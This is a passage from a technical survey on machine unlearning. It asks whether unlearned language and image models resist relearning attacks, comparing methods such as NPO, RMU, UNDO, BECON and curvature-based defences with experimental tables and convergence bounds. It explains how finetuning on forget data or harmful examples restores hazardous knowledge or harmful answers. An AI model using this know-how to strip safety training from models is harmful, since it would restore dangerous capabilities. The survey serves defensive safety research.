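The noise lowers test accuracy. After the attack, the Weight Distortion models classified about 90% of test images correctly, compared with about 93% for the weight-decay models. In general, the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. Weight Dist Reg was also sensitive to its settings, and its unlearning became easy to reverse when Siddiqui and colleagues used the same settings on a network with about twice as many parameters. On Imagenette, which has larger images, Weight Dist Reg's forget accuracy after the attack was 74%, compared with 93% for SCRUB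 and 64% for the reference.

### Paths between language models

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* looks for barriers between unlearned models, mostly language models. Two unlearned models count as connected only if every point on the path between them keeps the retain loss low and the forget loss high. A barrier on the forget set is therefore a stretch of the path where the forgotten content comes back. Besides straight lines, the study tries curves of the form

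φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_1 + 2t(1 − t)θ_12 + t²θ_2,

where training chooses the middle point θ_12 to keep the path good.

Smooth paths often connect unlearned models. On MUSE, forgetting and usefulness both held steady along a path between two models that had been unlearned using NPO with different random seeds. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU sometimes gave smooth paths too, but between models that had unlearned badly. On TOFU, barriers along the paths shrank as the model or the forget set grew. The largest barrier, averaged over the forgetting measures, fell from 18.1 for a one-billion-parameter model forgetting 1% of the authors to zero for an eight-billion-parameter model forgetting 10%. Unlearning quality was worse in the smoother cases, so the absence of a barrier doesn't show that unlearning succeeded.

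Changes to the training procedure separated the models more than a change of seed did. The average maximum barrier was 3.0 between models trained with different seeds. It rose to 8.1 between a model trained with a first-order optimiser and one trained with a second-order optimiser, which also uses curvature, and to 8.8 when only one of the two models saw its examples in a planned order. But the argument about relearning depends on how far each unlearned model is from the original, which a barrier between two unlearned models doesn't measure.

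The study also tests blends of the original and unlearned models along the line between them. On MUSE, the blended model behaves much like the original for much of the way, and strong forgetting appears only near particular points. Verbatim recall declines first and knowledge of the content later. A relearner who moved back along this line would therefore regain the knowledge first, perhaps after covering only a small part of the distance, which counts against distance as a defence. Finetuning needn't follow this line, but the same order appeared in the smoothing experiments, where knowledge returned while verbatim recall stayed low.

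Models that share a basin aren't necessarily equivalent, either. Along one path between RMU models, scores for forgetting and retained knowledge were nearly constant, while a measure of privacy leakage varied across its full range, from −100 to 100. Most unlearned models were not linearly connected to the retrained reference on the forgetting measures. NPO was the exception, but in the same study a model unlearned with NPO quickly recovered the forgotten knowledge when finetuned on Wikipedia text.

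The averaged model that resisted this attack combined the weights of two NPO models and three evenly spaced models from a path between them. Before the attack, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 21.5% for the average and 24.1% for ordinary NPO. Greater distance from the original model probably doesn't explain the resistance. If the path is straight, the average is its midpoint, which can't be further from the original than the more distant endpoint, though it could be if the path is curved.

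### The same outputs from two starting points

The most informative experiment on whether convergence protects a model is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher was the retrained reference, so the student's target was exactly the behaviour that unlearning is meant to produce.

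In the language version, the original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The task was to forget Korean, and the reference model was trained only on the English. A second version used a 300-million-parameter model that had learned arithmetic and had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues trained two students on the same data, one starting as the original model and the other as a randomly initialised network. The loss was the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions, which meets the first two conditions for convergence because it cannot fall below zero and can reach zero at finite logits. It fell towards zero for both students, so both came close to a global minimum. Both also behaved almost exactly like a model that had never learned the forgotten skill.

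They then finetuned both students and the teacher on the forget data for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens for Korean. They tried ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001 and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started as the original model relearned Korean and multiplication much faster than the teacher, while the student that started from random weights relearned them at nearly the same speed as the teacher. The difference between the students appeared at every learning rate.

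Comparisons between published methods usually change several things at once. Here only the starting point differed, while the loss, target, data and network size were the same. A convergent loss with an ideal target was therefore not enough to make the model that already knew Korean resist relearning it. Many parameter settings produce the same outputs, and training that starts from the original model can reach a setting that retains most of what that model knew. The models are small, and neither student matched the teacher perfectly, but Korean was still easy to restore after unusually thorough training of the original model.

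### Distilling a suppressed model

A developer who had the retrained reference wouldn't need to unlearn anything. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a teacher in which ordinary unlearning had suppressed the skill, and distilled that teacher into a randomly initialized network, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. The teacher still contains the skill, but the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

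One teacher was trained with a method that makes predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about the loss from guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A student trained on this teacher's outputs can therefore learn a good deal of English but almost no Korean.

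The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the model trained on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher answered only 62% of the retained problems correctly and still got 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method. Distillation passes on the teacher's failures as well as its successes, so the teacher needs to be unlearned well first.

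Unlearning and then distilling into a new network works without sorting the whole training corpus into safe and unsafe text. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation used the rest without labels. But training a new network from scratch takes about as much compute as the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

### Starting from damaged weights

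To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start the student somewhere between the suppressed model and a random network:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN.

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise networks, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model it replaces. With α = 0 the student starts as an intact copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retained tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once. The method is called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs.

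Raising α increased both resistance to relearning and the training needed for repair. For Korean the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic the benefit became substantial only from about α = 0.55. The noise scale, β, mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) also worked. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the model trained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. At α = 0.6, the student needed text equal to about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic.

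In these two tasks, UNDO balanced usefulness and resistance to relearning better than any of the methods Lee and colleagues compared it with, including sharpness-aware unlearning and UNDIAL. Like UNDO, UNDIAL trains towards a reachable target, but it starts from intact weights.

The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which was trained on two trillion tokens, but they could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many, so the repair was incomplete.

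| Share of the old weights replaced (α) | MMLU after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

With α = 0.6, the repaired model did no better than guessing. The experiments therefore used α = 0.25, which made the hazardous knowledge slower to return but gave a trade-off similar to that of methods that need less computation. Developers with the original corpus and enough computing power could train for longer. Those who already distil their models to reduce running costs could unlearn first with little extra computation. For anyone else, repairing a model damaged enough to resist relearning strongly takes too much computation.

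### Which weights move

UNDO changes both how far a student starts from the original and how much of the original's content survives, so its results can't show which of the two makes relearning harder. Comparisons between finetuned language models are also ambiguous. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method moved the weights much further than NPO and a related method did, and was much harder to reverse. But unlike the other two, it also acts directly on the model's internal activations.

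*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested distance more directly on TOFU. It measured recovery by the rise in extraction strength, which reflects how readily a model completes a forgotten answer. The table gives averages for a one-billion-parameter Llama model over three forget-set sizes and three kinds of finetuning data (retain, forget and a mixture). Selective pruning, an older method, and Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), a new one, both set chosen weights to zero.

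| Method | Distance from original | Rise in extraction strength | Utility after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.198 | 0.598 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.122 | 0.583 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.420 | 0.594 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.193 | 0.518 |
| FRP | 81 | 0.058 | 0.517 |
| Selective pruning | 121 | 0.079 | 0.513 |
| Retrained reference | – | 0.008 | 0.591 |

The pruned models' weights moved about a hundred times further than the others', and these models recover less, as the distance hypothesis predicts. This pattern does not hold within each group. NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but RMU recovered more than three times as much. On the three-billion-parameter model, selective pruning moved the weights over a hundred times further than NPO but still recovered about twice as much.

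Across 30 models that had kept their general abilities, the rank correlation between distance and recovery under the mixed attack was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models at a greater distance always recovered less. Leaving out the models made with FRP weakened the correlation to −0.10.

The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose measures which weights have moved. For a weight W_ij that multiplies input j, they compute its importance for forget text relative to retain text,

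F_ij = |W_ij| x_j^f / (x_j^r + ε),

where x_j^f and x_j^r are the typical sizes of that input on the two kinds of text, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Swapping the two sizes gives the importance for retain text, R_ij. If D holds the squared change in every weight, the score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for the retain set. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, and −0.74 without the FRP models, so the result doesn't depend on including a method designed around the same idea as the score. The score is too coarse to rank ordinary finetuning methods reliably.

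A single linear unit, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why this works. The gradient for each weight contains its input as a factor, so if x₂ is zero on all retain text, gradient descent on that text never changes w₂. A change of 0.1 to w₂ therefore survives any amount of such finetuning, while even a change of 10 to w₁ may be undone. Finetuning on forget text activates x₂ and can train w₂, so the protection should be weaker against it. In the mixed attack, extraction strength rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for FRP and from 0.13 to 0.33 for NPO, while the retrained reference stayed at 0.07.

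FRP also makes the model less useful. On Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger setting reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58% to 43%, and finetuning on retain data did not raise it again. But the same setting reduced MMLU accuracy from 79% to 67%, and the finetuning raised it only to 71%.

### Minor components of the activations

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* points the same way with its finding that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions of the activations, where relearning easily reverses the change. It finds the directions v_1, v_2 and so on by principal component analysis, in order of how much the activations vary along them. Let h_0, h_u and h_r be the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. The share of the unlearning change that lies along direction k is

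|⟨h_u − h_0, v_k⟩| / Σ_j |⟨h_u − h_0, v_j⟩|,

and the fraction of that change which relearning reverses is

⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_0, v_k⟩.

If the activation along some direction is 5 at first, −5 after unlearning and 4 after relearning, the fraction reversed is 0.9.

The simplified theory that predicts faster recovery along the dominant directions also predicts that unlearning concentrates there, because the squared change along a direction is proportional to the variance σ_k². The theory assumes that the relearner's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, and that the network behaves almost linearly during training. It also suggests that longer finetuning might not help, because minor directions seem to encode details specific to individual examples, so gradients from different examples tend to cancel there. This argument is weaker if the relearner has the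 exact examples.

The best evidence is a controlled comparison. Before computing the unlearning loss, the experimenters removed either the dominant directions or the same number of middle-ranked or random ones. All the runs used a loss that makes the MLP layers' outputs unlike their original values, and all filtered dominant directions out of the gradients. The attack again used 80% of the forget set.

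| Directions removed | Cybersecurity, before → after attack (%) | Biology, before → after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| Dominant | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Middle | 19.6 → 36.9 | 22.5 → 29.3 |
| Random | 19.9 → 37.6 | 21.6 → 29.7 |

Removing the dominant directions was the only change that made a clear difference, and MMLU was between 64% and 66% in every case. The effect is modest and depends on how the removal is done. In the biology test, removing two directions left accuracy after the attack at 36.7%, worse than removing none, while removing between four and 32 gave 24–26%. Treating the average activation as an ordinary part of the data, instead of removing it as its own direction, also made the biology result worse than the baseline.

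This agrees with the finding about individual weights. Finetuning changes a weight only through the activations that pass into it, so it can do little to reverse a change to a weight whose inputs are small or hardly vary on the finetuning data.

### Distance without removal

Neither distance nor a barrier can by itself protect a model from relearning. Reordering the hidden units in the layers of an unlearned model that relearns easily, along with the weights into and out of those units, changes none of its outputs. Gradient descent and Adam update every weight by the same rule regardless of its position, so the reordered model relearns at exactly the same speed. But its weights are now far from the original model's, and the straight line between the two models usually crosses a high loss barrier.

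Distance and resistance often occur together because most ways of moving a model a long way also destroy some of its contents. Weight Distortion, for example, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, which moves the model a distance of about 66. But that distance is spread over so many dimensions that the model moves only about 0.02 along any particular direction, which adds almost nothing to the distance a relearner must cover in that direction. The model more likely resists relearning because the noise damages stored details throughout the network, and finetuning on retain data repairs only what those data can teach. The same explanation fits UNDO. It also fits the experiment with two starting points, where the random student resisted relearning because its weights contained no Korean to restore.

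Even a large change that falls mainly on the forgotten content can be easy to reverse. Among the eleven unlearned models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, RMU and a variant had changed a lot internally on the forgotten content and little elsewhere, yet they regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions. Across the eleven models, larger changes on the forgotten content went with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Part of that correlation arises because a model that forgot nothing has nothing to regain, but one would expect a negative correlation if larger changes were protective in themselves.

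## How far later training can be slowed

An unlearned model that still holds the content it was meant to forget could be safe enough if recovering that content took a long time. Relearning resistance is then the number of finetuning steps needed to recover it. Optimisation theory has formulas for how many steps gradient descent takes, and several groups have tried to build defences on them. These formulas all concern the loss that the relearner minimises, not the unlearning loss.

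### What the classical bounds depend on

Let ℓ be the relearning loss, θ_u the unlearned model and θ* the parameters that minimise ℓ. Three quantities appear in the bounds:

- D = ‖θ_u − θ*‖ is the distance the relearner has to cover.
- L, the smoothness constant, is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the parameters move. It is at least as large as the largest curvature. The textbook learning rate for gradient descent is 1/L, half the stability limit.
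- κ, the condition number, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives two bounds on the number of training steps. For any smooth loss, gradient descent finds a point with gradient no larger than ε within (LD/ε)² steps. If the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped), the best method that uses only gradients comes within ε of the lowest loss in about D√(2L/ε) steps. Doubling the distance D quadruples the first bound and doubles the second.

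A third bound applies when the curvature is positive in every direction. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, state it for gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L:

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ D²

With κ = 100, this guarantees that the squared distance falls to a hundredth of its initial value in 458 steps. With κ = 10,000, the same guarantee takes about 46,000 steps. Distance matters much less here, since starting ten times further away at κ = 100 adds only about 460 steps.

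These are all upper bounds, so they guarantee that training needs no more than a certain number of steps. Rosati and colleagues present theirs as the number of steps needed, but the proofs show only that this number is enough. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a bound that shrinks slowly therefore doesn't prove that learning is slow. Suppose the relearning loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, so that κ = 10,000. The bound is the same whichever direction the relearner has to move in. But at a learning rate of 1/100, a relearner who only has to move in the first direction arrives in one step, while covering 90% of the distance in the second takes about 23,000 steps.

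A large condition number therefore helps only if the forgotten content lies in the flat directions. The activation evidence in the previous section is discouraging, since unlearning mostly changed the directions in which relearning was fast.

### Minima that trap the relearner

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow later training. The first is to place the model at a local minimum of the relearning loss itself, where that loss is still high. Gradient descent could not leave such a point, so the convergence argument would need the model to be at one.

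They give three reasons for not relying on this. Results from random matrix theory indicate that high-loss local minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. Even where they exist, finding them is computationally intractable, and training with added noise can escape them.

None of this proves anything about language models, because the hardness results cover worst cases and random matrix theory describes typical networks, not deliberately modified ones. Traps do exist in small models. The 14-point classifier described earlier ended at a poor local minimum of its retain loss, and finetuning did not get it out. But that classifier has very few parameters. A model with billions of parameters has many more directions in which the loss might fall, and the loss would have to rise in all of them for the model to be trapped.

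The second way is to increase the distance. Rosati and colleagues expect this to help little because pretrained models already lie close to good solutions for most finetuning tasks and earlier defences based on gradient ascent failed.

Their own defence targets the remaining factor, curvature. It raises the largest curvature without changing the model's outputs, until any stable learning rate is too small to have an effect. They applied it to an unlearned eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At a strong setting, ordinary finetuning wrecked the model within about ten steps at all five learning rates they tried. The defence alone had changed scores on general benchmarks by at most about one point.

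The defence worked about as well on a model that had unlearned nothing. Two models with the same outputs, and hence the same forget loss, can therefore respond very differently to finetuning, whether or not either has forgotten anything. The defence also blocks harmless finetuning.

### The area under the relearning curve

The number of steps to recovery depends on what counts as recovered. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid choosing a threshold by measuring the whole relearning curve. They finetune the unlearned model on the forget set, subtract the lowest achievable loss from the loss at each step, and add up the differences:

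delay = Σ_t [ℓ(θ_t) − ℓ(θ*)]

The formal definition is an integral over unlimited training, which they approximate with a finite number of steps.

A large area can mean either slow recovery or a high starting loss. The excess loss sums to 8 if it starts at 4 and halves at every step, but also if it starts at 0.4 and shrinks by 5% per step. The first model comes within 0.01 of the lowest loss in nine steps, while the second takes 72.

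For gradient descent with a learning rate matched to the largest curvature, Tran and Woo prove that

delay ≤ κ [ℓ(θ_u) − ℓ(θ*)].

Each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the excess loss, so the excess loss shrinks at least geometrically, and its sum over all steps is at most κ times its initial value. With κ = 100 and an initial excess loss of 4, the delay is at most 400.

The proof assumes that the relearning loss is convex, that relearning always reaches the optimum, and that the condition number κ falls throughout training. Neural networks don't have convex losses. If they did, every local minimum would be a global one, and no choice of unlearning loss could leave relearning stuck in a worse minimum. Large networks also have many directions with almost no curvature, which make κ enormous and the bound nearly uninformative. Since this is another upper bound, raising it doesn't guarantee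 a longer delay.

Their method nevertheless tries to raise both factors in the bound. Each update is

θ_{t+1} = αθ_t + (1 − α)N_t − η∇L_r + cη∇ℓ,

where N_t is fresh random noise of the kind used to initialise networks, α is slightly below 1, and c sets the strength of forgetting. The last term is gradient ascent, which has no lower bound, and it raises the starting loss. Shrinking the weights and adding noise is meant to push the condition number back towards that of an untrained network. New noise arrives at every step, so the parameters never come to rest. Tran and Woo do prove a kind of convergence, but it is for the retained data: the bound on the retain loss falls exponentially to a floor, which is higher when there is more noise or stronger ascent.

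The method was also tested on image classifiers, including a ResNet-50 that had to forget a random 30% of its TinyImageNet training images. With noise but no ascent, the model classified 88% of the retained images and 51% of the forgotten ones correctly, compared with 93% and 47% for the retrained reference. Its relearning delay was among the longest at each of three learning rates. An earlier method, SalUn, also produced a long delay, but its model classified only 57% of the retained images correctly, so the delay may reflect damage that makes the model slow to learn anything.

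The results for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were the opposite. Tran and Woo added their two components to SalUn and to another existing method, ESD, to stop the generator from producing nude images, then measured how fast it relearned to produce them. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and the nudity score is the share of nude images. Lower is better for both.

| Method | FID | Nudity score | Relearning delay |
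|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.88 | 0.41 | 538 |
| ESD with ascent | 0.52 | 0.42 | 527 |
| ESD with noise | 0.51 | 0.22 | 524 |
| ESD with both | 0.43 | 0.33 | 517 |
| SalUn | 1.94 | 0.50 | 530 |
| SalUn with noise | 0.74 | 0.27 | 525 |
| SalUn with ascent | 0.63 | 0.34 | 524 |
| SalUn with both | 0.35 | 0.25 | 507 |

All six variants relearned faster than the method they were built on, although five of them had suppressed nudity better. Tran and Woo attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which they had to use here in place of plain gradient descent. That may be right, since the bound doesn't cover Adam. But within each group of four, relearning always took longer when the pictures were worse, as measured by FID. The differences are only 1% to 5% and have no error bars, so this is at most a hint that the delay partly measures damage.

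### Plateaus

A large condition number can't slow the early steps of relearning if the relearning loss ℓ is steep at the starting point, because each step of gradient descent with a small learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖∇ℓ‖². Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the unlearned model to be on a plateau, where the gradient of the relearning loss is small.

They support this with a lower bound on the remaining loss, which is the kind of bound that can actually prove slowness. Let G_t be the excess loss after t steps. For a small enough learning rate, a slightly simplified version is

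G_t ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ G_0 − (η/2) Σ_i (1 − 1/κ)^(t−1−i) ‖∇ℓ(θ_i)‖²,

with the sum running over the steps so far. The first term stays large if κ is large. The second stays small if the gradients do. The guarantee needs both.

A model can have a small gradient and still be far from relearning the content. Under the same assumptions, its excess loss can be as large as ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2σ_min), where σ_min is the smallest curvature. For example, a model with a gradient of length 0.1 can have an excess loss of 2 if σ_min is 0.0025 or less. Lowering the smallest curvature therefore makes it possible for training to plateau far from the optimum.

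High curvature in some other direction also helps, because it stops the relearner from making up for small gradients with a much higher learning rate.

The plateau has to be in the relearning loss, which can still be steep where a forget loss has saturated.

The theory overstates how well plateaus protect a model from relearning. It assumes positive curvature everywhere, so gradients never grow during stable gradient descent, and a plateau at the start protects the model for the whole run. In a real network the plateau may end. Suppose the model sits near the top of a hill in the loss, with curvature −1 in one direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step increases the displacement from the top by 10%, and the gradient grows with it. Making the initial gradient a thousand times smaller then delays relearning by only about 72 steps. Adam weakens the protection further because it largely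 cancels a uniform reduction in gradient size.

The resulting method, BECON, adds two kinds of terms to the training objective. One penalises the drop in the relearning loss after a short step along its own gradient, which to first order penalises the gradient's length. This resembles sharpness-aware training, except that it flattens the relearner's loss instead of the forget loss. The other kind is meant to raise the condition number. Measuring a large model's curvature directly takes too much computation, so BECON splits each batch of unwanted examples into small groups, then shrinks the smallest group gradient and enlarges the largest. These gradients are rough stand-ins for the smallest and largest curvature, and enlarging one of them counteracts the first penalty.

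Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON mainly on safety training, where the unwanted behaviour is giving harmful answers. They first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse, then finetuned it on an ordinary task with 20% harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers afterwards for three such tasks.

| Terms added in safety training | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics |
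|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Condition number only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Plateau only | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Both | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

Only the mathematics column clearly supports the claim that both are necessary. On the other two tasks, either one alone gives most of the benefit.

The unlearning experiment used NPO, with and without the BECON terms, to make Zephyr-7B forget WMDP-Bio, then finetuned both models on samples from the forget set. Before relearning, both models scored 26% on the hazardous questions, close to guessing. After three epochs of relearning, plain NPO reached 51%, while NPO with BECON was still at 26%. A second comparison varied the number of relearning samples. With 60 samples, plain NPO reached 63% and NPO with BECON reached 36%.

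This is a large effect, averaged over three seeds, but the test was mild. With four samples per update, 60 samples make only 15 steps per pass, and the learning rate was 0.00001 throughout. Nguyen and colleagues varied the rate in a separate test with purely harmful data. BECON kept harmful answers to 1% at 0.00001, but they rose to 34% at five times that rate. They also report no utility scores for the two unlearned models, so damage to the models could explain part of the gap.

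*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports less encouraging results. This progress report, posted on an online forum by the team behind MUDMAN (another unlearning method), summarises hundreds of small experiments over eight months. Its list of failed methods begins with "Dampening Relearning Gradients", which was based on the idea that relearning can't happen if its gradients are near zero. Three more methods on the list have the same aim, including one that silences the activations that feed into a weight so that finetuning can't update it. With almost every method the team tried, finetuning typically restored forget accuracy almost immediately.

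The report gives no numbers for these failures, and the team may have dampened gradients less effectively than BECON does, so the report doesn't refute the BECON result. But it makes that result more surprising and is a good reason to repeat the BECON experiment with longer runs and higher learning rates. Restricting updates to weights where the forget and retain gradients have the same sign helped in the forum experiments, as did repeatedly simulating a relearner during unlearning so that hidden content resurfaces and can be removed.

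### The same models at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of relearning times. They finetuned published unlearned models on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 255 others. TAR, one of the methods compared, is an earlier defence that also simulates finetuning attacks during training. The last row shows a model whose developers filtered the hazardous material out of its original training data.

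The table shows the average number of steps over three runs. Where the runs reached the limit of 510 steps, the final accuracy follows in brackets.

| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never unlearned | 48 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26 | 510 (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28 | 510 (51%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28 | 510 (46%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
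| TAR | 29 | 510 (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Gradient difference | 23 | 510 (44%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| Filtered training data | 41 | – | – | 510 (48%) | 126 |

Each run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled, or after 510 steps. The original model scores only about 50%, so the 60% threshold is higher than full recovery. At the lowest learning rate, NPO and RMU are therefore counted as lasting all 510 steps, although they ended at or above the original model's accuracy. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, even a model that has unlearned nothing takes 20 steps to finish a run. Compared with that baseline, NPO added about 20 steps and gradient difference about 50.

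Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. The three runs seem to have been checked every ten steps and then averaged. If so, the gap between 40 for NPO and 43 for its sharpness-aware version is one extra check in one run. The 223 for gradient difference has a standard deviation of 248, which fits two runs of about 80 steps and one that reached the limit.

Gradient difference still resisted relearning better than NPO. It took longer to reach 60% at every rate where both methods did, though only barely at the highest, and it recovered less at the lowest rate. The convergence argument predicts the opposite, because the forget loss in gradient difference diverges, while NPO's saturates and so comes closer to converging. The comparison is confounded, because the gradient-difference model started from a lower accuracy and may have been more damaged, and different research groups had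 tuned the two models. But the result doesn't support the idea that a forget loss closer to converging makes a model harder to restore.

The ranking also depends on the learning rate. Gradient difference lasted longest of the unlearned models at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and, by a negligible margin over TAR, at 10⁻⁵. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ it fell behind both TAR and NPO with SAM. Durations change even more. TAR held the relearner to 31% accuracy for 510 steps at the lowest rate, but for only 66 steps at ten times that rate. A study that tested only the lowest rate could have reported that most of these methods work.

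The most informative result comes from the model trained on filtered data. It started at 41%, well above every unlearned model, yet at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ it had only reached 48% after 510 steps. The exact figures aren't comparable because it has a different base model, but accuracy before the attack clearly didn't predict how long relearning would take.

### Accidents and adversaries

The usefulness of a delay depends on who does the finetuning. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety setting, in which nobody is trying to recover the content, from a security setting with a motivated attacker.

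Slowing relearning may be enough when someone restores the content by accident, because they use ordinary settings and stop when their own task is done. It may also be enough for a company that runs a finetuning service, since the company can fix the learning rate and the number of steps itself. In the experiments on safety training, when a quarter of the examples in a customer's dataset were harmful, BECON reduced harmful answers after finetuning from 28% to 7%. Most of the relearning tests in this section are harsher than an accident would be, because they finetune directly on the forgotten subject. No similarly broad comparison exists for harmless data, so it is hard to say how much accidental relearning would be slowed in the same unlearned models.

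An attacker who has the weights can choose the training settings and keep training. When Nguyen and colleagues finetuned BECON's model on harmful data alone, it gave harmful answers 1% of the time after five epochs, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. They conclude that their method slows harmful finetuning but doesn't prevent it.

Rosati and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods, a sufficiently informed adversary can undo this kind of slowing with computation that grows linearly with the size of the model. They conclude that controlling the speed of convergence can't guarantee security, though it may deter people with little skill or computing power.

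The theorem concerns only defences that make finetuning slower, not the removal of the content itself.
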